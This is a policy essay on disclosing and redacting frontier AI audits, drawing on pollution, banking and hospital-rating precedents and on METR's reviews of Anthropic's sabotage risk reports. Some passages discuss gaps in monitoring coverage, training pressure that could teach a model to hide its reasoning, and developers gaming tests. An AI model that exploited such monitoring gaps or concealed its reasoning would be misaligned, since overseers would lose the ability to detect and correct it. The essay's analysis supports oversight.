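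In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured both the truthfulness of audits and the pollution from plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many heavily polluting plants to have a yearly outside audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who measures its emissions in three seasons and sends the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than it usually cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

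The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them and changed their audits in four ways.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
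- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles from boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were least likely to attract attention.

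The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. Better incentives therefore changed how existing auditors behaved and didn't just attract more honest ones.

Plants with the new audits also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. A few extreme readings raise the 0.21 estimate, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities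 in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

This result supports the case for supervisor-only reporting, since the reports went to a regulator and not to the public. But publication didn't vary between the two groups, so the experiment can't show whether publishing the reports would have reduced pollution further or made any of the four changes unnecessary. The researchers also introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the other three.

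Publishing the old reports without fixing them could have done harm, because people living near the plants would have read that almost all the plants met the limit for airborne particles. Under Illinois's audit law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, which was also the basic weakness of the old Gujarat system.

### What happened when bank orders became public

Until 1989, American regulators generally kept secret the formal enforcement orders they issued to banks with unfixed faults. In 1985 the FDIC proposed publishing the orders, but only 57 of 768 comment letters were in favour, and banks warned that publication could cause runs. Congress made publication compulsory in August 1989, during a wave of failures among savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages.

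Publication seems to have changed how bank regulators behaved. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) found that they issued more orders, intervened sooner and relied more on signs of trouble that outsiders could also see. These changes were stronger in counties with higher newspaper circulation, which suggests that regulators were thinking about their own reputations. A regulator who was slow to act on a failing bank has more to explain if the public can see when she acted.

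The orders may have become less useful to readers. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* gives figures from an earlier draft of the study, in which orders grew by 46% and took another five and a half years of education to understand. They also contained more standard legal language. If AI auditors react the same way, publication could lead them to report faults sooner but describe them less clearly.

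Banks that received public orders improved their capital ratios and the quality of their loans. They also lost deposits, particularly uninsured ones, and lost more when newspapers covered the order. In the earlier draft, banks under public orders failed nearly nine months sooner than banks under secret orders had. Publicity may have destroyed some banks that could have recovered, as opponents had feared, but it may also have helped by stopping regulators from keeping hopeless banks open. We can't tell from the average time to failure which was more common.

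Besides changing publication, the law increased the fines regulators could impose, and the savings and loan crisis was putting pressure on every bank supervisor. Kleymenova and Tomy's 2021 working paper tests for the effects of the crisis and of competition from savings institutions, and its main results hold up.

A harder problem is that the earlier orders were secret, so Kleymenova and Tomy (2019), in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, identified them mainly from public documents that ended them after 1989. An order issued in 1986 and ended in 1988 would be missing. They used only the last four years before the law to limit this problem, but any missing orders would make regulators look less active under secrecy, which is also what the study found. I trust the direction of the result more than the exact figures.

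Publication doesn't guarantee that regulators will stay active either. According to American Banker's *Enforcement is down under Trump: is that a problem?*, regulators issued 75 orders and other formal actions against banks in 2023, but the number of new actions fell in 2025. Outsiders could at least count these actions, unlike the confidential warnings that examiners give banks.

### Bank stress tests

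In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary recession. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators published results for 19 banks and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino later studied the banks' share prices in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*. They found that investors had already worked out which banks would need more capital but not how much, and that banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls lost value.

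The bad results didn't set off a bank run. The government had promised to provide capital if investors wouldn't, so depositors learned about the problem and the solution together. An AI audit report could likewise describe a weakness alongside its repair or a temporary restriction on the model.

Economists disagree about how much of banks' stress test results to publish. When the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from its pandemic tests in 2020, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that disclosure was the main point of a stress test. Goldstein and Sapra (2013) are more cautious. In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, they favour publication overall because it makes the financial system more stable, but warn that it can make individual banks behave less efficiently, cause markets to overreact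 and discourage traders from doing their own research. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found no evidence that later American tests discouraged such research.

Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner describe a different danger in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018). In a simple version of their theory, ten banks each need to raise $100 million by selling loans. Five banks have loans worth $140 million and five have loans worth $80 million, but only the regulator knows which is which. Buyers offer every bank the average value, $110 million, so all ten raise enough. If the regulator publishes what it knows, buyers will offer the five weaker banks no more than $80 million, and those banks won't raise enough.

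In a crisis, secrecy may stop working. If each strong bank's loans are worth $120 million and each weak bank's are worth $60 million, buyers will offer only the average of $90 million, and no bank will raise the money it needs. Full publication would let the five strong banks raise it. But a group of five strong banks and two weak ones has loans worth about $103 million on average, so the regulator could save all seven by announcing that the group had passed, without identifying the weak ones. Goldstein and Leitner therefore conclude that a regulator should publish nothing in good times and only some of what it knows in bad times.

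Hiding a bank's weakness can save it from failure, and may save its customers too, but this is a poor reason to keep AI audits secret. Letting a developer with weak safeguards pass as a careful one does nothing to fix those safeguards and encourages people to rely on its models.

### Publishing the test as well as the result

Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests: how much do we need to know?* explains that Goldstein and Sapra wanted regulators to publish stress test results but keep their models secret, so that banks wouldn't "study to the test". The Federal Reserve has since moved towards publishing both. In 2025 it proposed publishing documents describing its models every year and letting the public comment on important changes.

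In September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes to make its stress tests more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. The vote was 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment each year on the hypothetical recessions used in the tests as well as the models. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will average each bank's results over two years (Bao, 2026, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). The Federal Reserve expects the changes together to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without much effect on their overall level.

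Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, cast the only vote against the changes. When the board proposed them, Barr (2025) warned in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* that disclosing the models and scenarios would help banks game the test and give "illusory comfort" about their strength. A bank could, for example, look safer without being safer by moving its money into assets whose risks the models underestimated.

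Banks reasonably answer that they can't plan well if a secret formula determines how much capital they need, and that outsiders can't find mistakes in a model they never see. Groups representing the banks sued for more transparency in December 2024 and welcomed the final rules. The new system is too recent to show who is right.

AI auditors face the same choice, but a published test may be easier for a developer to game than for a bank. A developer can train its model directly on the test, while a bank has to rearrange its investments. An auditor could publish her methods and a few examples but write new questions each year. Critics could then check her approach without the developer seeing the new questions in advance.

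### Published ratings of hospitals

In 1990, New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania soon followed. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere. After publication, surgeons shifted toward operating on healthier patients. Sicker patients did worse, and the cost of treatment rose. Surgeons knew things about their patients that the adjustment missed, so they could improve their ratings by avoiding difficult cases.

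Hospitals may also have changed what they told the state. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from about 7% in 1989 to 17% in 1991. Recording more illness lowered a hospital's adjusted death rate. Actual illness was unlikely to have risen so quickly, though some of the increase was probably due to better record-keeping.

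Deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply in New York, as supporters of the ratings often mention, but they also fell in Massachusetts, which didn't publish ratings at the time.

A frontier developer could also avoid difficult cases. It could promise less in its framework if readers counted broken promises, or classify fewer incidents as serious if readers compared serious incident counts. An auditor can discourage this by reporting any change in definitions since the previous year, even a legal one.

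### Published ratings of polluters

Pollution ratings had a more encouraging result in Indonesia. In 1995 the government began rating factories from gold, for the cleanest, to black, for those that made no effort to control their pollution. That June it named only the five factories that had earned a green rating. It told the others their ratings privately and gave them until December to improve before it made the ratings public. By then, the number rated black had fallen from six to three.

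Jorge García López, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah later compared rated factories with factories outside the programme. They estimated that two measures of water pollution fell by about 32%, with the strongest response from factories with poor records. The government hadn't chosen factories at random, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, but it does concern publication.

Publicity may not explain all of the programme's effect. Afsah, Allen Blackman and Damayanti Ratunanda surveyed factory managers and found that the programme had worked largely by showing them how much their own plants polluted and how they could reduce that pollution. Managers could have learned the same things from a confidential audit.

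*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), by Mark Buntaine, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in China that separated publicity from private pressure more cleanly. The government already published emissions readings from thousands of factories. When a factory exceeded its limit, volunteers complained either publicly to the regulator on the social media site Weibo or privately, depending on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned the factory. Public complaints reduced violations and pollution substantially, while private ones had a smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when the researchers added likes and shares to the public posts.

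This result suggests that publicity can work by getting a regulator's attention, but it isn't a test of publishing an audit, because the volunteers weren't publishing ratings and both groups' emissions were already public. It still helps the case for a public version alongside a supervisor's full report, especially where the supervisor has been slow to act, as in New York City's enforcement of its hiring law.

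### Does confidentiality make people more candid?

In bank supervision, most of the evidence on candour is testimony from supervisors and bankers, who say that frank discussion depends on secrecy. Both groups speak from experience, but they also benefit from keeping outsiders away from their work. Researchers have also developed the claim in theory. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure*, for instance, argues that publishing routine examination results could make it harder for supervisors to collect information, but this argument is a prediction and does not measure how banks have responded.

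*Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015) presents a model in which a supervisor that keeps results confidential can get banks to tell the truth only by treating them more leniently. A bank that admits to a risky loan won't do so again if the admission always brings the harshest response. In the model, publication is better when the supervisor's own estimates are relatively inaccurate. Tests of AI models are still unreliable, so this would count in favour of publishing AI audits, though the model was built for bank capital and leaves out the danger that publication could help attackers.

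A change at the Federal Reserve provides better evidence. Its interest-rate committee had long recorded its meetings, but most members believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members became less willing to voice disagreement afterward.

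In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse the same transcripts. They also found signs that publicity increased conformity, particularly among newer members. But newer members prepared more thoroughly too, and the researchers' measure of influence suggested that this benefit was larger than the loss from conformity.

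A committee member whose words will be published under her name has more reason to be cautious than an engineer whom an auditor won't identify. But the committee's transcripts stay private for five years, while an AI audit might appear within 30 days. The engineer also risks losing her job, and delaying publication does little to protect her if her manager reads the report first.

Protection from punishment may matter more than secrecy. In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports of their own mistakes confidential and generally protected the controllers from penalties. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. This is some of the clearest evidence that changing the rules can get people to speak up, but because Denmark introduced both protections together, it doesn't show how much confidentiality achieved by itself. An AI law could protect employees' names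 and jobs without keeping the auditor's conclusions secret.

### Only a few developers

Some kinds of public pressure work only when customers have many similar businesses to switch to. Kleymenova and Tomy found in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* that depositors who leave a bank after a public enforcement order mostly move their money to other banks in the same or a neighbouring county. Deposits return in the years after the order ends. An AI developer's customers have far fewer alternatives than bank depositors do.

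Publicity can also frighten other companies into behaving better. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that after a press release about serious violations of American workplace safety rules at one workplace, others nearby in the same industry committed far fewer violations. Johnson estimated that achieving the same improvement would have taken 210 extra inspections. Frontier AI has too few companies for a warning to spread that widely, and a supervisor could inspect all of them anyway.

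But publicity can work even where most customers can't switch suppliers. Since the late 1990s, American water companies have had to give customers an annual report on contamination and violations. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts and found that the larger ones, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their violations by 30–44%. The pressure probably came from complaints, local politics or managers' embarrassment. AI developers could feel similar pressure, though the public can understand contaminated water more easily than a weak safeguard.

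The Gujarat reforms don't need a large market. A supervisor could assign and pay auditors even if it oversaw only five developers, and it could have a second team repeat part of each audit. If an auditor ran 500 tests on a model, the second team could secretly choose 100 and run them again, which would give the supervisor plenty of results to compare from a single company. Checking a judgement, such as whether a framework is strict enough, would be harder.

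## Whether secrets can be removed without removing the finding

Even a truthful audit can mislead the public if the developer removes the wrong passages before publishing it. Some passages must be removed, because an auditor with good access will see information that could hurt people if published. Whether she can remove them and keep her conclusion depends on the kind of secret they contain.

### Five kinds of sensitive information

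A trade secret, such as a method for training a better model on the same number of chips, is valuable because competitors don't have it. Publishing it hurts the developer and its investors, though the harm fades as competitors catch up or the method goes out of date. The auditor can usually report her finding without revealing the secret. For example, she can report that the developer filtered material on nerve agents out of its training data, as it promised in its framework, without explaining how the filter works.

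An unrepaired security weakness endangers the developer's customers, and many other people if a thief could use it to copy a dangerous model. Repairing the weakness removes most of this danger, and until then the auditor can describe the weakness without explaining how to exploit it. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, a coding tool, from 10% coverage to nearly 100%. Readers learned that there was a large gap in monitoring, but not how to exploit it.

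Information that would help someone build a weapon can harm people anywhere and may stay dangerous for decades. In biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may be too sensitive to publish, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The auditor can still give a verdict, for instance that the model helped novices complete a step that normally requires an expert, but readers will have to take most of it on trust.

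An audit may also contain personal data about the users whose conversations the auditor sampled and the employees she interviewed. A user's medical history stays sensitive for life, and an engineer who criticised her manager may need protection for as long as she works in the industry. The auditor rarely needs a name to support a finding, but colleagues could still identify the engineer without one if the report quotes "a member of the biosecurity team" and the team has only three members.

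Facts that are merely embarrassing are the hardest to separate from a finding, because the finding itself is usually what is embarrassing. If managers released a model before the testers had finished, the auditor can't leave that out and still report what happened. Publishing such a fact damages only the company's reputation, and the damage fades with time. Neither the Illinois Act nor OpenAI's agreement with Apollo allows redaction because of embarrassment, so a developer that wants to hide the fact has to give a different reason. Someone who can read the redacted text therefore needs to check whether that reason is true.

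### How METR judged Anthropic's redactions

Anthropic first let METR do this in 2025, for a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which an AI model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) said it removed text from the public version because some of it would have directly increased the risk of misuse and some would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR, an internal review team and Anthropic's technical employees more broadly had access to the removed text, so many people could have noticed a dishonest cut.

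METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does METR agree with the reasons Anthropic gave in public?
3. Balance: do the redactions weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency?
4. Materiality: does any redaction bear on a point where METR substantially disagrees with the report?

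The fourth criterion matters most to readers. If the developer and the reviewer disagree and the evidence is redacted, nobody else can judge who is right.

METR used the same criteria in March 2026 for a report on sabotage by a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May it published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which assessed whether that model could automate scientific research.

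| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages removed from Anthropic's report | Relatively small; METR gave no number | Five | None for METR to judge |
| Reasons given | Two general ones | One for each passage | Not applicable |
| METR's verdict | Justified on balance | Justified, with two reservations | Not applicable |
| Influence of the removed text on METR's view | Important on one subject | Not large | Not applicable |
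| Changes to METR's own review for confidentiality | None | One criticism reworded | None |

The passages removed in 2025 described how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how the models differed from one another and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this so that readers could be confident the rest of the text was complete.

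In March 2026 Anthropic attributed four of the five cuts to "intellectual property protection" and the fifth to public safety. METR accepted these labels with small corrections, which it could make only because it had read the hidden text. It noted that one of the first four passages contained no intellectual property, only commercially sensitive information, and it would have added operational security as a reason for the fifth cut. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

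METR agreed with Anthropic's redactions nearly every time, which could mean that Anthropic redacted carefully or that METR was reluctant to offend it. Anthropic had to review METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement, and in both 2026 reviews it could also veto publication. It gave up that veto over METR's work in October 2026. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

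Readers could sometimes learn what kind of evidence METR had relied on even when the details were redacted. In the pilot, part of the case for the safety of Claude Opus 4 was that it wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model. Anthropic had removed the supporting details, and METR recommended that it summarise them. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", but did not publish the figure. Effective compute is the amount of computing that a fixed set of methods would have needed to reach the same performance, so it reflects both the computing used in training and improvements in method.

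### Evidence that never reached the report

A developer can also keep a fact secret by leaving it out of the report, so there is no redaction to review. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for the March review but didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published any of the information it supplied privately.

METR partly made up for this by marking where private answers had changed its mind. For instance, it had objected that Anthropic hadn't explained why Claude Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained privately, and METR withdrew the objection under the label "Issue resolved by private correspondence". Readers can tell from the label that METR found the explanation convincing, though they can't see the explanation itself. METR also disclosed some of what it had learned. Anthropic's scan of its training tasks for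 incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them, though a basic human check found nothing more worrying in that group.

In the May review, METR had no specific redactions to judge, but Anthropic's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic wrote that none of them believed Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with modest improvements to its tools. Five had at first answered differently, as Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere. Anthropic said that these five had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic after it followed up. In March, METR had called a similar description of the survey somewhat overstated.

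By May METR had more private detail about those conversations and could show that the sentence was wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, as METR explained in its original review. The sentence was public, but only someone with access to unpublished evidence could find the mistake. An auditor who checked only the redactions would have missed it.

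Anthropic was expected to correct the sentence, so METR dropped the criticism from an updated review but published both versions. It had done the same in March, posting reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of the report (METR, 2026). The later review lists the criticisms METR removed after Anthropic's revisions, including two it had considered significant. Publishing both versions prevents a developer from quietly correcting its report and then presenting the milder review as the only one.

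Anthropic has largely remained free to choose whether anyone outside the company reviews its redactions. In its April 2026 report on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, it promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask all of them to comment on it. When *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed the August report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, had the authority to request an external review but hadn't done so. SecureBio's later review covers only one chapter.

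### What METR left out of its GPT-5 evaluation

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 is an earlier case, in which the evaluator's own text lost passages. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, answered a question about it on the forum LessWrong by listing what METR had removed:

- details and specific wording of an "assurance checklist", the assumptions about the model that METR had asked OpenAI to confirm
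- some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August

He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list helps readers see, for example, that METR removed no test scores. But the third item doesn't fit easily into any class of secret, and an outsider can't tell whether the missing context was confidential or just awkward for someone.

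Sato considered OpenAI's review reasonable for a document that wasn't meant to be a robust instrument of formal oversight. That defence wouldn't work for an audit required by law. OpenAI kept a similar power over METR's June 2026 post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it. A legal team might reasonably look for trade secrets, but a communications team's usual job is to protect the company's reputation.

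METR could say more in its Anthropic pilot, two months after GPT-5. It published the full checklist of assumptions but not Anthropic's answers, so readers could see what METR had asked and critics could point out questions it had missed.

### Different reports for different readers

Brundage and colleagues propose making several versions of each audit report, so that one redacted text doesn't have to suit every reader. Contributors to their paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that would benefit from more demand for audits.

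The developer's board and relevant executives would get the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. Other employees and relevant government bodies could read a lightly redacted version. The public would get a standard summary of the audit's scope, conclusions and level of assurance. The company could write its own summary, but the auditor would attest that it was fair.

The auditor's attestation that the developer's published account is fair guards against misleading claims that redaction rules would allow. Suppose the auditor finds that a developer kept 38 of its 40 promises, and that both broken promises concerned its most dangerous model. The developer could write that it had kept 95% of its promises. This would be true and reveal no secrets, but a conscientious auditor wouldn't call it fair. The Illinois Act doesn't require this attestation.

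The level of assurance is a partial substitute for evidence that readers can't see. At the lowest of four levels, the auditor spends a few weeks and relies heavily on the company's own statements. At the second, she spends several months and bases her conclusions mainly on evidence she has gathered herself. The third requires years of continuous access, and the fourth should detect even deliberate, well-funded deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the fourth infeasible today and the third very difficult at best. A reader who sees "level 1" next to a favourable conclusion knows that it depends heavily on what the company told the auditor, even without knowing what that was.

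They also want the full report to contain enough reasoning for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps and reach a similar conclusion. The public still couldn't check the evidence, but would no longer depend on one person's reading of it.

However, each additional copy of the full report increases the chance of a leak. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality, and keeps the most sensitive in a silo within the organisation. Even so, in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. The May attempt failed and the consequences were limited, but METR (2026) treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A regulator that receives full reports from every developer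 would be an even more attractive target. It could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive sections at the developer's offices, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for auditors.

### When the secret is the finding

In both of METR's sabotage reviews, the hidden facts that caused the most difficulty were about how a new model differed from the previous one. A developer often argues that a new model is safe because it resembles an old one that has caused no disaster. The best evidence for or against that claim is how much the training changed, which is also what competitors most want to know.

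In 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Claude Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have developed dangerous goals. Anthropic privately described the changes in scale and training to METR, which also ran its own tests and concluded that the changes might be too large for the older model's behaviour to offer much reassurance. METR's draft revealed too much about the changes, so METR reworded the criticism before publication. The published version keeps the finding, but readers can't tell whether "too large" means twice as much training or 20 times as much. METR classed the issue as minor and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing information. With a more dangerous model, whether people ought to worry could depend on the size of the changes.

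Publishing a range instead of an exact figure might help. If METR could have written that training had grown by a factor of three to ten, specialists could have judged its concern for themselves, and competitors would have learned less.

The person who reads the secret may not be able to verify it either. METR couldn't directly check the estimate of effective compute that Anthropic gave it in the 2025 pilot, so anyone who relied on that part of the review had to trust Anthropic as well as METR. An outsider's questions can still expose errors. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report.

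### When harmless facts combine

Removing every secret from a report may not be enough, because readers can combine what is left with other public information. Suppose auditors report that a new model used ten times the effective compute of its predecessor. That figure alone does not show how the developer trains its models, but a competitor could estimate from the power consumption of the developer's data centres that the new model used only twice as much actual computing. The competitor could then infer that better methods supplied the remaining fivefold gain. It would know that those methods exist and roughly how much it would be worth spending to find or steal them.

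Attackers can combine facts about different companies. One developer might publish an audit finding that a particular monitoring product failed to detect an intruder, and the product's maker might list its other customers on its website. Neither company has published a secret, but an attacker now has a list of possible targets. A developer redacting its own report would have little reason to look for such connections, while a supervisor that read every developer's audit could see them.

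A developer may want to withhold a fact that looks harmless because a reader could combine it with other facts to work out a secret. American intelligence agencies call this argument the mosaic theory and have used it to withhold documents that looked harmless. It can justify hiding almost anything, since any fact might matter to someone who already knows the rest. A developer that relies on it should have to tell the reviewer which other facts a reader would need and what the reader could then do.

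### Checking the redactions

Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists. The arbitrator would need to read and understand the full text, and shouldn't depend on either the developer or the auditor for future work. The disputed passage should stay out of the report in the meantime, because publication can't be undone. Withholding it gives the developer a reason to drag out the dispute, so the arbitrator needs a deadline, such as the FRONTIER Act's 30 days.

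Delayed release would suit some kinds of secret better than others. The developer could publish the account of a security weakness a few months after repairing it, and a training method once it had retired the model. Instructions for making a weapon should stay secret indefinitely, as should most personal data. Merely embarrassing facts don't qualify for a delay. Few people may care about the model by the time a passage appears, but eventual publication can still discourage abuse, because a manager tempted to label an embarrassing paragraph a trade secret has to consider that journalists will read it in three years and see that she mislabeled it.

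A public log of redactions could start immediately. American courts have required something similar in freedom of information cases since 1973. An agency that withholds documents has to list them and justify each omission, and a judge can inspect them in private. An entry in an AI audit might record that the developer removed 40 words about a training method as a trade secret, that the auditor agreed, that the passage didn't affect her conclusions, and that the developer would reconsider the redaction in January 2029. METR already supplies much of this in its reviews, but it discusses the redactions mostly as a group, so readers can't match each comment to a particular redaction.

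METR's experience with the employee survey suggests that the log should also cover evidence that was left out of the report. The auditor could list each kind of unpublished evidence she relied on and say how it changed her view.

The auditor should also list what the developer refused to show her. Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. They cite accounting standards as a precedent, under which an accountant who can't obtain enough evidence has to qualify her opinion or decline to give one. An AI auditor who followed that rule wouldn't have to guess what the developer was hiding, but she couldn't report that its safeguards worked.

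## How the arrangements would handle the same audit

The five positions are easier to compare when applied to the same audit. The audit described here is invented, including the company, the dates and every number.

A frontier developer called Larkmoor receives its annual audit report on 1 March 2029. The auditor has found three problems.

- **Skipped reviews.** Larkmoor's framework promises a safety review before employees put a model to a new internal use. Staff skipped the review for 15 of 100 such deployments, and 12 of the 15 involved the newest model.
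- **A security weakness.** An old backup system can copy that model's weights without a second employee's approval. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Larkmoor hasn't patched the weakness and says that replacing the system will take until August.
- **A worrying biology test.** Larkmoor has told the public that the model gives novices no more help with dangerous biology than a search engine does. The auditor asked 40 novices to plan a laboratory procedure. Nine of the 20 who used the model succeeded, compared with four of the 20 who used a search engine. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about one time in eleven, so the result is a warning rather than proof.

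These findings will go out of date at different speeds. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of a company's governance, of the systems around a model and of the model itself. They expect conclusions about governance to last longest and conclusions about a model to lose their value fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. In 2030 the skipped reviews might still be evidence of how Larkmoor is run, while the biology test might apply to a model it no longer uses.

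### Five ways to disclose it

This comparison assumes that supervisor-only reporting works like bank examination, and that publication at the developer's discretion works as it does under the White House accord. Under conditional publication, Larkmoor has 90 days, until 30 May, to satisfy a supervisor that it has fixed each problem. The supervisor can publish any problems that remain but can't order Larkmoor to fix them. The required public version follows the Illinois Act. Where the auditor decides whether to publish, she has the same terms that METR has at Anthropic.

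In April, Larkmoor carries out the 15 missing reviews and changes its software so that nobody can start an unreviewed deployment. Employees are still using the backup system on 30 May.

| Who decides | Skipped reviews | Security weakness | Biology test | Who can force a correction | What the public could infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor only | Supervisor gets full details on 1 March | Supervisor gets full details on 1 March | Supervisor gets full details on 1 March | Supervisor | Nothing about Larkmoor |
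| Developer | Board committee gets the auditor's report in March | Board committee gets the auditor's report in March | Board committee gets the auditor's report in March | Board | Very little, since Larkmoor may have had a bad audit or none |
| Conditional publication | Supervisor on 1 March; public never | Supervisor on 1 March; public gets a general description after 30 May | Supervisor on 1 March; public after 30 May if the supervisor considers it uncorrected | Nobody directly, but delay leads to publication | In June, that Larkmoor left a security weakness open for three months |
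| Public version required by law | Public gets the number and an explanation by 31 March | Public and state see that Larkmoor removed a passage on security | Public gets the conclusion by 31 March, without dangerous details | Nobody directly; the attorney general can seek a penalty | Larkmoor broke a promise and is withholding something about security |
| Auditor | Public gets the number in June | Public gets a general description in June, subject to redactions | Public gets the result of a larger test in June | Nobody | What the auditor examined and chose to report |

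The arrangements differ most over the skipped reviews, even though publishing them is safe. Illinois would make Larkmoor disclose them within 30 days. Under conditional publication, the public would never hear about them, because Larkmoor fixed the problem easily. If Larkmoor controlled publication, it could truthfully announce in May that it had reviewed all 100 deployments.

Even under the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed, the auditor would have to judge whether completing 85 reviews out of 100 amounts to having "substantially complied", a phrase the Act doesn't define. Her judgement could affect a lawsuit, because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million if the 15 skipped reviews count as one violation, but $43 million if they count separately,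 because each violation after the first can cost $3 million. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts each day separately, so 15 unreviewed deployments that each ran for 30 days could cost up to $450 million. Larkmoor would be publishing evidence against itself, and would have a strong reason to argue with the auditor about the count before she signed.

A supervisor with power to order changes has the clearest advantage in dealing with the security weakness. It could make Larkmoor disconnect the backup system in March. Illinois officials might not know which system was at fault, because they receive the redacted report. Larkmoor would have to report a subsequent theft of the weights to Illinois only if it resulted in death or injury, or in the kind of catastrophe the Act covers. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to the federal government within 72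 hours of any unauthorised access to the weights.

Under conditional publication, the public would learn about the weakness because Larkmoor had not yet fixed it. This would be useful to customers, who might ask Larkmoor to hurry, but it would also give thieves about two months to look for the backup system before Larkmoor replaced it.

The biology test doesn't fit conditional publication well, because Larkmoor disputes it and nobody has said what would count as a correction. Larkmoor could train the model to refuse more questions, or withdraw its claim that the model is no more helpful than a search engine. If the supervisor accepted the additional refusals as a correction, the public might never learn that the earlier claim was doubtful.

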